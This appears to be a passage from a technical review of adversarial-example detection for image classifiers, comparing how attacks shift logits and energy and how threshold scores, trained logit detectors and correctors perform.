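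Researchers often assume that adversarial images have high energy because they are unlike natural ones. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), for instance, describes training a model to give them higher energy than training images, but this doesn't show that they have higher energy in an ordinary classifier. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports that attacks raise the *joint energy*, a different quantity equal to the negative of the correct class's logit. The correct logit therefore falls, but the overall energy can also fall if a wrong logit rises enough.

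Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, measured the overall energy of images under untargeted PGD. With 40 steps and a limit of 8 grey levels, the attacked images had much lower energy than natural ones, and the two distributions barely overlapped. More steps lowered the energy further.

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the same formula for cross-entropy. The loss is the joint energy minus the overall energy, so an untargeted attack can increase it by lowering the correct logit or by lowering the overall energy. The paper's supplement reports that PGD brought the average energy to near −50 in three networks of different depths trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. That corresponds to an average top logit between about 45 and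 50. On CIFAR-10, the final energy varied more between networks, and PGD lowered the energy less in deeper ones.

*Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compares ten attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The table gives the results in terms of the log-sum-exp, which rises when the energy falls. The entry for FAB comes from the 2024 paper and covers CIFAR-10 only.

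| Attack | How it works | Log-sum-exp under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, APGD | Many steps that increase cross-entropy; APGD adjusts its step size | Higher |
| PGD-KL | Many steps away from the original softmax output | Higher |
| Diff-PGD | PGD combined with an image-generating model | Higher |
| FGSM | One step that increases cross-entropy | Lower |
| APGD-T | Many steps towards a chosen class | Lower |
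| FAB | Looks for the smallest successful change | Lower |
| Carlini–Wagner, APGD-DLR | Change the gap between logits | Unchanged or slightly lower |
| Square | Random search without gradients | Almost unchanged |

The results for FGSM and FAB agree with the lower logits on MNIST. Mirza and colleagues suggest that FGSM's single step only roughly maximises the loss. FGSM computes its gradient at the original image, before the class has changed, and does not recompute it. This would make no difference in a linear network with two classes, because the best direction would be the same everywhere. In a real network the best direction changes along the way, and PGD can switch to a direction that raises the wrong class's logit after crossing the decision boundary.

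The result for APGD-T is harder to interpret. Mirza and colleagues argue that a targeted attack reverses the signs in the cross-entropy, so it raises the overall energy while raising the target's logit. This is plausible at the start, when the log-sum-exp nearly equals the correct class's logit. Once the target dominates, the log-sum-exp nearly equals the target's logit, and the two effects cancel. AutoAttack's standard APGD-T also uses a targeted form of the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy. The measurement therefore shows how this attack behaves, but is weak evidence for their explanation.

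An attack can raise the logits without causing a wrong answer. In the 2024 test on CIFAR-10, PGD-KL shifted the energy about as much as PGD did, but the network still classified about 30% of the attacked images correctly. For some images, the correct class's logit had increased. The attack is designed to make the softmax output differ from the original one, and it can do this by pushing already small probabilities even closer to zero. A detector that looks for large logits might therefore flag images on which the attack has failed.

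### Why the network matters

The direction can change even when the attack stays the same. *Adversarial training* teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, using new attacks on the training images at each step. Mirza and colleagues found that during adversarial training with PGD, natural and attacked images had similar energies at first, but the attacked images came to have higher energy as the network began to overfit. In an ordinary network, PGD gives attacked images lower energy than natural ones.

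An even sharper change can occur when training uses a single-step attack, which takes less compute. The network may lose its resistance to PGD within a few rounds of training, which researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. In the 2025 study, Mirza and colleagues report that attacked images had about the same energy as natural ones before this happened, and that most had far lower energy afterwards. The architecture and the attack stayed the same, so only the weights had changed.

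In adversarially trained networks, raising the logits can even undo an attack. Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, change each incoming image slightly to lower its energy before classifying it. Such a step raises the log-sum-exp, whose gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)} = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k(x)$$

The step weights each class by its probability, so the class already ahead gets more weight. For two classes, the paper proves that the correct class can still overtake a leading wrong class if the network is locally linear, the step is large enough and the correct logit responds strongly enough to changes in the image. If the wrong logit is 1 higher, the gradient of the correct logit must be more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as long as that of the wrong logit.

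This is apparently common enough in robust networks to be useful. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the method raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 35.0% to 37.7%, against an attacker who knew about it. Accuracy on natural images fell from 64.0% to 63.1%. This modest gain on attacked images means that in such a network, an image can move towards the correct class as its log-sum-exp rises.

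### Why the mean logit could go either way

None of this explains the reversal in the mean logit. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so an attack moves the mean only as a side effect of changing the features.

Write $\bar w$ for the average of the class weight vectors. When an attack changes the image from $x$ to $x'$, the mean logit changes by

$$\bar z(x') - \bar z(x) = \bar w \cdot \big(\phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

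The constants $b_k$ cancel because they are the same for both images, so the mean logit rises if the change in the features has a positive dot product with $\bar w$ and falls if the dot product is negative.

Plain gradient descent conserves the sum of the class weights, so $\bar w$ keeps its random starting value. Training can still change the mean logit indirectly by shaping the features, but the loss does not directly push it up or down. The same attack could therefore raise the mean logit in one network and lower it in another that differs only in its starting weights.

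Weight decay shrinks $\bar w$ but may not eliminate it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which are common values for ImageNet, 150,000 steps would shrink it to $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, of its starting length. The remainder could let an attack shift the mean logit slightly but consistently, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on their networks.

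This doesn't carry over directly to the MNIST network, which Aigrain and Detyniecki trained with the RMSProp optimiser. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Suppose the gradients for one feature's weights in three classes are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to zero, and their recent sizes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The rescaled values are −1, 2 and 2, which sum to 3, so the average weight changes. Many such steps can move $\bar w$ away from its starting point in a direction that depends on the training data.

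That might have given natural digits a high mean logit, which would fall whenever an image activated the learned features less strongly. This would fit Aigrain and Detyniecki's finding that the mean logit was also lower for random noise, for images from other datasets and for digits partly covered by a black patch. A low mean logit in that network therefore indicated many kinds of unusual image, not just attacks. Training the same network several times, with RMSProp and with plain gradient descent, would show whether the optimiser or the starting weights determine the direction of the shift.

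## Can a single threshold catch adversarial images?

The simplest detector computes one number per image, such as the softmax confidence, the top logit or some summary of all the logits, and flags the image if that number is on the wrong side of a threshold. A single threshold can flag only numbers that are too low or only numbers that are too high, but attacks can move them either way, depending largely on when the attack stops.

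### Thresholds on softmax

A lower limit on softmax confidence should catch attacks that stop soon after the class changes, such as the images near 50% confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel found easy to spot. They also used a measure of how far the whole softmax output is from an even spread over the $K$ classes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution:

$$D = \log K + \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

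With ten classes, $D$ runs from 0, when all classes are equally likely, to 2.30, when one class has all the probability. $D$ is 1.61 when the probability is split evenly between two classes, and 2.25 when one class has 99% and another has 1%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how much harder an attack becomes when the adversarial image must also have a normal $D$. They measured $D$ on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, then ran an iterative attack for up to 1,000 steps with a penalty that kept $D$ close to its mean on natural images.

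| Allowed distance from the natural mean | Attacks that succeeded | $L_2$ distortion | $L_\infty$ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 0.103 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 0.153 |

Even the loosest limit more than tripled the mean $L_2$ distortion. The largest change to any pixel value grew much less, from about 21 to 26 grey levels out of 255. Both measures of distortion were slightly smaller at a limit of half a standard deviation than at a full one, so tighter limits did not make the attack steadily harder. Most attacks still succeeded at every setting. Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that combining several detectors would force attackers to make more visible changes.

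An attacker who raises the wrong class's softmax confidence to nearly 1 doesn't need this disguise. Natural images that the network classifies confidently already have a $D$ close to the maximum of 2.30, so an upper limit on $D$ can barely separate adversarial images from them. Softmax confidence has the same problem because it can't exceed 1, while logits have no maximum.

### An upper limit for each class

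In their 2019 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues proposed flagging images whose top logit is higher than any natural image is likely to reach. Their rule has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network, keep those that it classifies correctly, and group their top logits by class.
2. For each class, find the first quartile $Q_1$, below which a quarter of these logits lie, and the third quartile $Q_3$, below which three quarters lie. The interquartile range (IQR) is $Q_3 - Q_1$.
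3. Set the threshold for the class at $Q_3 + k \cdot \mathrm{IQR}$, where $k$ is a constant that the engineer chooses.
4. Flag a new image if its top logit exceeds the threshold for the class that the network assigns to it.

Suppose nine training images of the digit 7 have top logits of 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20. The quartiles are 12 and 16, so the IQR is 4. With $k = 3$, the threshold is 16 + 3 × 4 = 28. The detector flags an image that the network classifies as a 7 with a logit of 31, but accepts one with a logit of 25. It also accepts one with a logit of 4, which is well below all nine training logits, because the rule has no lower limit.

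Quartiles make the threshold insensitive to a few extreme images. If the largest logit in the example were 200 instead of 20, the mean would rise from 14 to 34, but the threshold would stay at 28. Ozbulak and colleagues also used quartiles to avoid assuming a particular distribution, because the logits were distributed very differently across classes, datasets and networks. Their results support this choice. If logits followed a normal distribution, only about one natural image in 850,000 would exceed the threshold at $k = 3$. On CIFAR-10, the actual share was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400.

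Separate thresholds are also needed because the typical size of logits differs between classes. *TriScore* (2026), which describes a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, reports that some classes receive systematically larger logits on ordinary images even when the evidence for them is no stronger. A single threshold would have to be high enough for the class with the largest logits, so an attack aimed at a class with small logits could inflate them considerably without crossing it.

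The next table gives the published results for five pairs of dataset and network. The false alarm rate is the share of natural images that the rule flags.

| Dataset and network | False alarms at $k = 1.5$ | False alarms at $k = 3$ | Smallest $k$ with no false alarms | "Space covered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
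| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1.2% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

These false alarm rates are low. At 0.07%, a service that receives a million natural images would wrongly flag about 700. Ozbulak and colleagues chose each value of $k$ in the fourth column so that no image in the training or test set would exceed its threshold. This choice guarantees zero false alarms on those images, but new images might still exceed the threshold.

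An engineer can avoid this problem by setting thresholds on one group of images and counting false alarms on another. The detector in *Learning to Verify* also has a threshold for each predicted class, but it uses a second network's probabilities instead of logits. Its thresholds were chosen to flag 5% of the natural images in a separate calibration set. On test images from three datasets, the false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

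### What "space covered" measures

The last column of the table is easy to misread as a detection rate. Ozbulak and colleagues made 500 adversarial images for each of ten classes per dataset, using BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and recorded the highest logit $A_c$ that they reached for each class. With $T_c$ as the threshold for class $c$ and $M$ as the number of classes, the space covered is

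$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_c \frac{A_c - T_c}{A_c}$$

For each class, this metric takes the range from zero to the highest adversarial logit and calculates the share that lies above the threshold. It then averages these shares over all classes. The caption of the results table describes the metric as an approximate share of adversarial examples detected, but the formula uses only the adversarial image with the highest logit for each class.

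The digit 7 has a threshold of 28. If one of the 500 attacks reaches a logit of 140 and the other 499 stop at 20, the space covered is (140 − 28)/140, or 80%, but the rule catches only one attack. If all 500 attacks end between 29 and 35, the rule catches every one, but the space covered is just 20%. The paper reports no detection rate, so we can't tell from its figures of 26% to 89% how many attacks the rule would catch.

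The evidence also doesn't establish that the rule becomes more effective at higher resolution. The highest adversarial logit was about 7 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and about 200 times larger on ImageNet. Resolution may have contributed, since more pixels give an attacker more ways to raise a logit, but the networks and the number of classes changed as well. A larger maximum logit also doesn't mean that a typical attack exceeds the threshold more often.

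A single threshold would miss many attacks. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's MNIST network, attacks lowered the top logit. If the top logits of natural digits were roughly normally distributed, the rule with $k = 2.2$ would set the threshold near 35 and miss nearly all of the BIM and DeepFool images.

Ozbulak and colleagues wrote that the rule can't identify all adversarial examples by itself, and that an attacker who knows about it can keep the logits below the threshold. They recommended it as a first filter that needs little computation, to be used before a more complex detector. Setting the thresholds takes one pass over the training images, and checking an image takes a single comparison.

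### Scores that treat low logits as suspicious

Some detectors developed for out-of-distribution inputs do the opposite and flag images whose top logit is low. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposes one, *MaxLogit*, which uses the negative of the top logit as its suspicion score.

MaxLogit, which scores an image by its highest logit, was proposed as a replacement for softmax confidence because large datasets contain many similar classes. A network may recognise a dog in a photograph but be unable to distinguish between two breeds. If it gives each breed a logit of 20 and a third class a logit of 2, the softmax confidence is only 50%, even though the image is familiar and its top logit is high. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar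 images from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the gain was only 0.14 percentage points.

The *energy score* is the negative log-sum-exp of all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, flag images with high energy scores. Softmax confidence works less well, they explain, because its logarithm is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar images, so the subtraction removes much of the useful difference. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exps of 11.19 and 7.11.

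Liu and colleagues compared softmax confidence with energy on six sets of unfamiliar images, setting each threshold to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. On average, the softmax threshold wrongly accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar images, and the energy threshold wrongly accepted 33.0%. The average AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% with softmax to 91.9% with energy, so most of energy's advantage appeared around the threshold they chose.

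### Why no score is best for every network

Later comparisons show that neither logit score reliably beats softmax confidence. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images that each score wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. The first three rows come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025), and the rest from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025). The last row uses CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions.

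| Network and familiar images | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d, ImageNet | **77.8%** | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 75.0% | 66.4% | **64.3%** |
| Swin Transformer, ImageNet | 54.2% | **47.9%** | 48.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | **37.2%** | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| CLIP, 100 ImageNet classes | 49.9% | **46.7%** | 52.5% |

Shijo and colleagues trace the differences to the lower-ranked logits. High values there make an image look more familiar under energy and less familiar under softmax confidence, and they don't affect MaxLogit. Which score works depends on whether familiar images have higher or lower values at those ranks, and this varied between networks.

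Their own method, ATLI, learns the direction for each network. It sorts the logits of each image and standardises the value at each rank with the mean and standard deviation from the training images. It then adds the average of a selected set $M$ of ranks to the top value:

$$S(x) = \tilde z_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} s_i\, \tilde z_{(i)}$$

Here $\tilde z_{(i)}$ is the standardised $i$-th largest logit, and $s_i$ is +1 or −1. Shijo and colleagues choose the ranks and signs using simulated unfamiliar inputs, which they make by blending pairs of training photographs and by drawing unlikely feature vectors. Using 100 of the 1,000 ranks, ATLI wrongly accepted an average of 47.8% of unfamiliar images across six networks, compared with 54.5% for MaxLogit and 58.3% for softmax confidence.

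*LogitGap*, from the paper by Liang, Hou and colleagues, is simpler. It is the average distance between the top logit and the others:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=2}^{K} \big(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\big)$$

For (16, 4, 2), the distances are 12 and 14, so the score is 13. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar. A refined version uses only the $N$ highest logits, because the lowest logits overlapped heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images. With $N$ set to 20% of the number of classes, LogitGap wrongly accepted 44.2% of unfamiliar images in the CLIP test above.

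The full version of LogitGap is the top logit minus the mean logit, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$. It therefore ranks images almost exactly as softmax confidence does at a very high temperature. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the score, so its success doesn't show that the absolute level of the logits is useful.

How well a detector works also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found that no detector was best for all of them. Some modern training methods, such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, narrowed the range of top logits and made familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. *CORE* (2026) reports that logit scores were more consistent across architectures than other kinds of detector, but also notes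 that they can't detect an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits.

All these comparisons used unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones. An unfamiliar photograph may activate a network's learned features less strongly, whereas an attacker can deliberately strengthen the features of a wrong class.

### The same scores under attack

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested these scores on adversarial images in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. Their PGD and FGSM attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR and 4 on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for treating low confidence, a low top logit or a low log-sum-exp as suspicious.

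| Attack | Dataset | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 39.6% |
| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 27.0% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| PGD | ImageNet | 4.1% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| FGSM | ImageNet | 70.5% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
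| DeepFool | ImageNet | 60.8% | 63.4% | 63.8% |

On ImageNet, a PGD image had a higher top logit than a natural image in more than 99.8% of comparisons. MaxLogit and energy scores therefore rated the attacked images as more typical of the training data than real photographs. Softmax confidence made this error slightly less often, so using logits made detection worse in this case.

LogitGap would probably fail in the same way. Lorenz and colleagues also tested ODIN, which in effect scores an image by its top logit minus the mean logit, and its AUROC against PGD on ImageNet was 0.9%.

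Reversing the direction of the test turns an AUROC of 0.12% into 99.88%. This is better evidence for an upper limit on the top logit than the "space covered" figures, because it comes from ordinary PGD with a small budget. It still doesn't give a detection rate for the interquartile-range rule, whose thresholds lie far above the values for most natural images. On CIFAR-10, the reversed AUROC for MaxLogit is only about 60%. Beadini and Masi found much clearer separation with the same limit of 8 grey levels, so the result depends on more than the budget.

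An upper limit would also miss the attacks that a lower limit can catch. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, reversing the MaxLogit score would reduce the AUROC from 84.9% to 15.1%. DeepFool was harder to detect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet even with a lower limit, probably because natural images in those datasets often have low softmax confidence too. Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation that such attacks are easy to spot therefore applies mainly to tasks where the network is usually very confident.

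*Your Classifier Can Do More* reports that natural and adversarial images have almost the same distribution of energy in adversarially trained networks, so a threshold may do little to separate them, whether it flags high or low energy.

An engineer could use two limits and flag images whose top logit is either too low or too high. This would cover both DeepFool and strong PGD attacks but cause more false alarms. An attack can also leave the top logit between the limits, as when it changes the logits from (16, 4, 2) to (4, 16, 2). Softmax confidence, MaxLogit, energy, LogitGap and ATLI all give the two images the same score because they ignore which class each logit belongs to. Separate thresholds for each class help only if 16 is an unusual value for the wrong class. Otherwise, a detector would have to learn which combinations of logits are normal for each class, and Li and colleagues thought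 a few fixed rules could hardly do this for 1,000 classes.

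## How well do detectors trained on logits work?

A small neural network can learn from examples which combinations of a classifier's logits are suspicious, without receiving the image. In published tests, such detectors caught many attacks that a threshold on softmax confidence missed, but their success depended heavily on which attacks the training data included.

### Introspection-Net

Aigrain and Detyniecki's detector, Introspection-Net, passes the classifier's ten logits through three layers of 128 units and produces one number, which should be 1 if the classifier's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It has about 35,000 weights, so it adds little computation to classifying an image.

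Aigrain and Detyniecki trained one copy of their detector for their digit network and another for a wide residual network, a much deeper classifier, on CIFAR-10. Each copy learned from 5,000 natural images and 700 images from each of eight other sources: three attacks (BIM, FGSM and DeepFool), two kinds of random noise, two unrelated image collections, and ordinary errors. To get enough errors, they covered part of each image with a black patch and kept the images that the classifier then got wrong. They discarded adversarial images that failed to fool the classifier. The test set had 2,000 images from each of the same sources.

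The last two columns of the table give the share of misclassified images that each method flags when it also flags 5% of correctly classified natural images.

| Classifier | Wrongly classified images | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Introspection-Net | Flagged, softmax confidence | Flagged, Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 76.0% | 95.8% | 44.9% | 86.2% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 85.6% | 97.9% | 31.9% | 91.3% |
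| MNIST | DeepFool | 98.1% | 98.2% | 100% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Ordinary errors | 86.3% | 87.8% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 14.4% | 97.9% | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 89.5% | 94.4% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 95.0% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary errors | 67.6% | 69.8% | 21.8% | 24.6% |

Introspection-Net's largest lead over softmax confidence, 83.5 points for BIM on CIFAR-10, overstates the benefit of logits. BIM images usually had a higher softmax confidence than natural ones, so flagging high confidence instead of low would have scored 85.6% and cut the lead to 12.3 points. However, this reversed rule would score only 10.5% on FGSM and 5.0% on DeepFool, while Introspection-Net works on all three attacks with a single score.

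Introspection-Net did worse than the baseline on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10. These images had an average softmax confidence of 54.0%, against 94.8% for correctly classified images, so a plain threshold already separated them well. Introspection-Net could in principle have computed softmax confidence from the ten logits it received, so its input can't explain the shortfall. More likely, using one small network for eight kinds of image required a compromise.

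A detector can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. On FGSM images from CIFAR-10, Introspection-Net had an AUROC of 94.4% but flagged fewer than half of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. Using logits made little difference in detecting ordinary errors on either dataset.

Introspection-Net had an advantage over the baseline because it was trained on hundreds of images from every source in the test, whereas the baseline is a fixed rule. It had the same advantage on random noise and unrelated images, where its AUROC was at least 99.1%. Aigrain and Detyniecki also tested the Trust Score, a nearest-neighbour method that uses no adversarial images, but it scored only 56.1% on BIM for CIFAR-10. A small network trained on softmax confidence alone might have done much better than the baseline or the Trust Score, for example by learning to flag both middling and extremely high values.

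Aigrain and Detyniecki called the need for adversarial training data one of Introspection-Net's main drawbacks. They proposed looking for a detector that learns only from the logits of natural images. They didn't test whether Introspection-Net could recognise an attack left out of its training.

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022), which adapts logit-based detection to text classifiers, mentions a 2021 detector by Wang and colleagues that uses a recurrent neural network to find differences in the logits of manipulated inputs.

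### Logits or probabilities as input

A fairer comparison trains the same detector once on logits and once on softmax probabilities. Aigrain and Detyniecki did this in a follow-up paper, *How the Softmax Activation Hinders the Detection of Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. In some settings, the average AUROC fell from 98.0% with logits to 56.8% with softmax probabilities.

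The large drop doesn't prove that the probabilities lacked the necessary information. In the 2019 workshop paper, softmax confidence, which needs no training, averaged an AUROC of 73% over the eight sources for MNIST and 79% for CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence is just the largest probability, so a detector that receives all the probabilities could learn to use it. If the two papers used similar images, the trained detector that averaged 56.8% did worse than softmax confidence alone, so it must have missed information in its input.

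Softmax saturation is a likely reason. The probabilities for the logits (16, 4, 2) and (40, 4, 2) differ by at most 0.000007, so a small network that takes them as input, with weights of ordinary size, produces nearly the same output for both. The logarithms of the second-largest probability are about −12 and −36, which a network can easily tell apart.

Log-probabilities would also avoid this squeezing, but nobody seems to have published a test with them as input. The comparison of logits with probabilities therefore supports feeding detectors logits in practice, though accurate log-probabilities might work just as well.

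### Recovering the original class

Li and colleagues tried to recover the correct class of an attacked image from its logits alone. They ran an attack on the ImageNet training images and recorded the classifier's logits for each image before and after the attack. They then trained a second network, the corrector, to predict the correct class from either set of logits. They gave it the logits of a natural image 30% of the time so that it would also learn to leave the classifier's answers on natural images unchanged.

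The corrector takes 1,000 logits, passes them through a hidden layer of 10,000 units and produces 1,000 new logits. It has about 20 million weights, several hundred times as many as Introspection-Net. When Li and colleagues removed the hidden layer, so that each new logit was just a weighted sum of the original ones, recovery of PGD images on ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% to 41.9%. Adding layers also made recovery worse.

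The next table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with and without correction.

| Classifier | Natural images | Natural images, corrected | PGD images | PGD images, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

For ResNet-50, correction raised accuracy on PGD images from zero to nearly its normal level, at a cost of 2.28 points on natural images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share $a$ of all images comes from PGD, the gain equals the loss when

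$$72.39\,a = 2.28\,(1-a)$$

which gives $a \approx 3\%$. If only one image in a thousand were adversarial, the corrector would spoil about 30 correct answers for each one it rescued.

An engineer could avoid much of this harm by using the corrector only as an alarm that flags any image whose class it changes. Li and colleagues don't report detection rates, but their results imply a lower limit. PGD made ResNet-50 misclassify all 1,000 images in a set that it normally classifies correctly. The corrector restored the correct class for 75.4% of the attacked images, so the alarm's true positive rate would be at least that high. The corrector also changed the class of 3.5% of the natural versions, which would be the alarm's false positive rate.

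Results were much worse for Carlini–Wagner attacks. A corrector trained on these attacks recovered 66.8% of the adversarial images but changed the class of 17.2% of the natural ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this attack leaves a less regular pattern because it uses a different objective and explicitly keeps the perturbation small.

### Why DenseNet did better under attack

Surprisingly, correction after an attack gave DenseNet-121 an accuracy of 88.29%, higher than the 74.47% the network achieves on natural images. Even if the corrector recovered every image that the network had originally classified correctly, it must also have corrected at least 54% of those the network had originally misclassified. Without the attack, correction lowered accuracy to 72.20%, so the attack must have added information about the correct class.

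Li and colleagues compare this to *label leaking*, which Kurakin and colleagues described earlier. When an attacker computes FGSM from the correct label, the perturbation depends on that label, and a network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Its accuracy on FGSM images may then exceed its accuracy on natural ones. Earlier work found this only for one-step attacks and reported that it disappeared under iterative ones. PGD takes many steps from a random starting point, and the corrector doesn't have access to the pixels, so Li and colleagues describe their result as an extension of the problem.

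The label could leak into the logits through the attack's loss. Untargeted PGD keeps pushing the correct class's logit down, even after the network's prediction has changed. Suppose a photograph of a husky originally has logits of 20 for "husky", 17 for "malamute" and 14 for "wolf", and the attack changes these to −5, 10 and 9. The similar classes still have fairly high logits, but the husky logit is conspicuously low. A corrector could learn that this gap marks the class the attacker wanted to avoid. This would work even if the network had originally mistaken the husky for a malamute, because the attack uses the true label.

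The ResNet-50 results fit this explanation. If the 1,000 selected images are typical of those that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, they account for about 57 of the 72.39 points of corrected accuracy. The remaining 15 points must come from images that ResNet-50 had misclassified before the attack, so the corrector classified about 60% of those correctly. It classified almost none of their natural versions correctly.

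So some of the recovery comes from how the attack uses the label. A targeted attack minimises the loss for its chosen class and doesn't single out the correct class, so the correct class's logit may be less informative. Li and colleagues concentrated on untargeted attacks and didn't measure whether this happens.

### The supporting classes

To find out which logits the corrector relies on, Li and colleagues calculated how its output changes with each input. For an image whose correct class is $i$, they scored every class $k$ by

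$$S_k = \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_k} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{l}\frac{\partial g_l}{\partial z_k}$$

where $g_i$ is the corrector's output for class $i$ and $C$ is the number of classes. A high score means that a small increase in logit $k$ raises the output for the correct class more than the average output. They recorded the ten highest-scoring classes for each image, and called the ten that appeared most often across all images the *supporting classes*.

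For PGD on ResNet-50, the same few classes kept appearing, whatever the picture showed. The most prominent was "manhole cover", which also lowered the average output the most in the correctors for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. When Li and colleagues lowered the logits of the supporting classes by 20, correction almost always failed, and very often the answer remained the attacker's wrong class.

This suggests that the corrector uses the "manhole cover" logit to detect an attack, and then presumably uses the other logits to identify the correct class. The "manhole cover" logit can hardly show whether the original image was a husky or a teapot, but without its signal, the corrector seems to treat the logits as those of a natural image and leaves the class unchanged. It remains unclear why PGD affects this logit in particular.

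### Correctors and unfamiliar attacks

Li and colleagues also tested each ResNet-50 corrector on attacks it hadn't trained on. The table gives the share of attacked images for which each corrector recovered the correct class. MIM is a version of BIM that adds momentum, so each step also depends on the gradients from earlier steps.

| Corrector trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on MIM | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on Carlini–Wagner |
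|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

Correctors transferred well between PGD and MIM, which are nearly the same attack, but a corrector trained on DeepFool failed against both. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the original class still has the second-largest logit, almost equal to the largest. A corrector can therefore learn to choose the runner-up when the top two logits are close. Li and colleagues found that for DeepFool, the class that mattered most was always the correct one, which is consistent with this rule. PGD images usually have a large logit margin, as confident natural images do, so the rule would not change their predicted class.

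The low transfer from DeepFool to the Carlini–Wagner attack (19.2%) is more surprising, because with $\kappa = 0$ this attack should also produce images near the boundary. To save time, Li and colleagues limited it to 25 iterations and four search steps for the constant $c$. The search may often have stopped before finding the smallest successful perturbation, leaving a larger margin than DeepFool does. Their own explanation is that DeepFool's patterns are simpler, so a corrector trained on the more complex attack also covers them.

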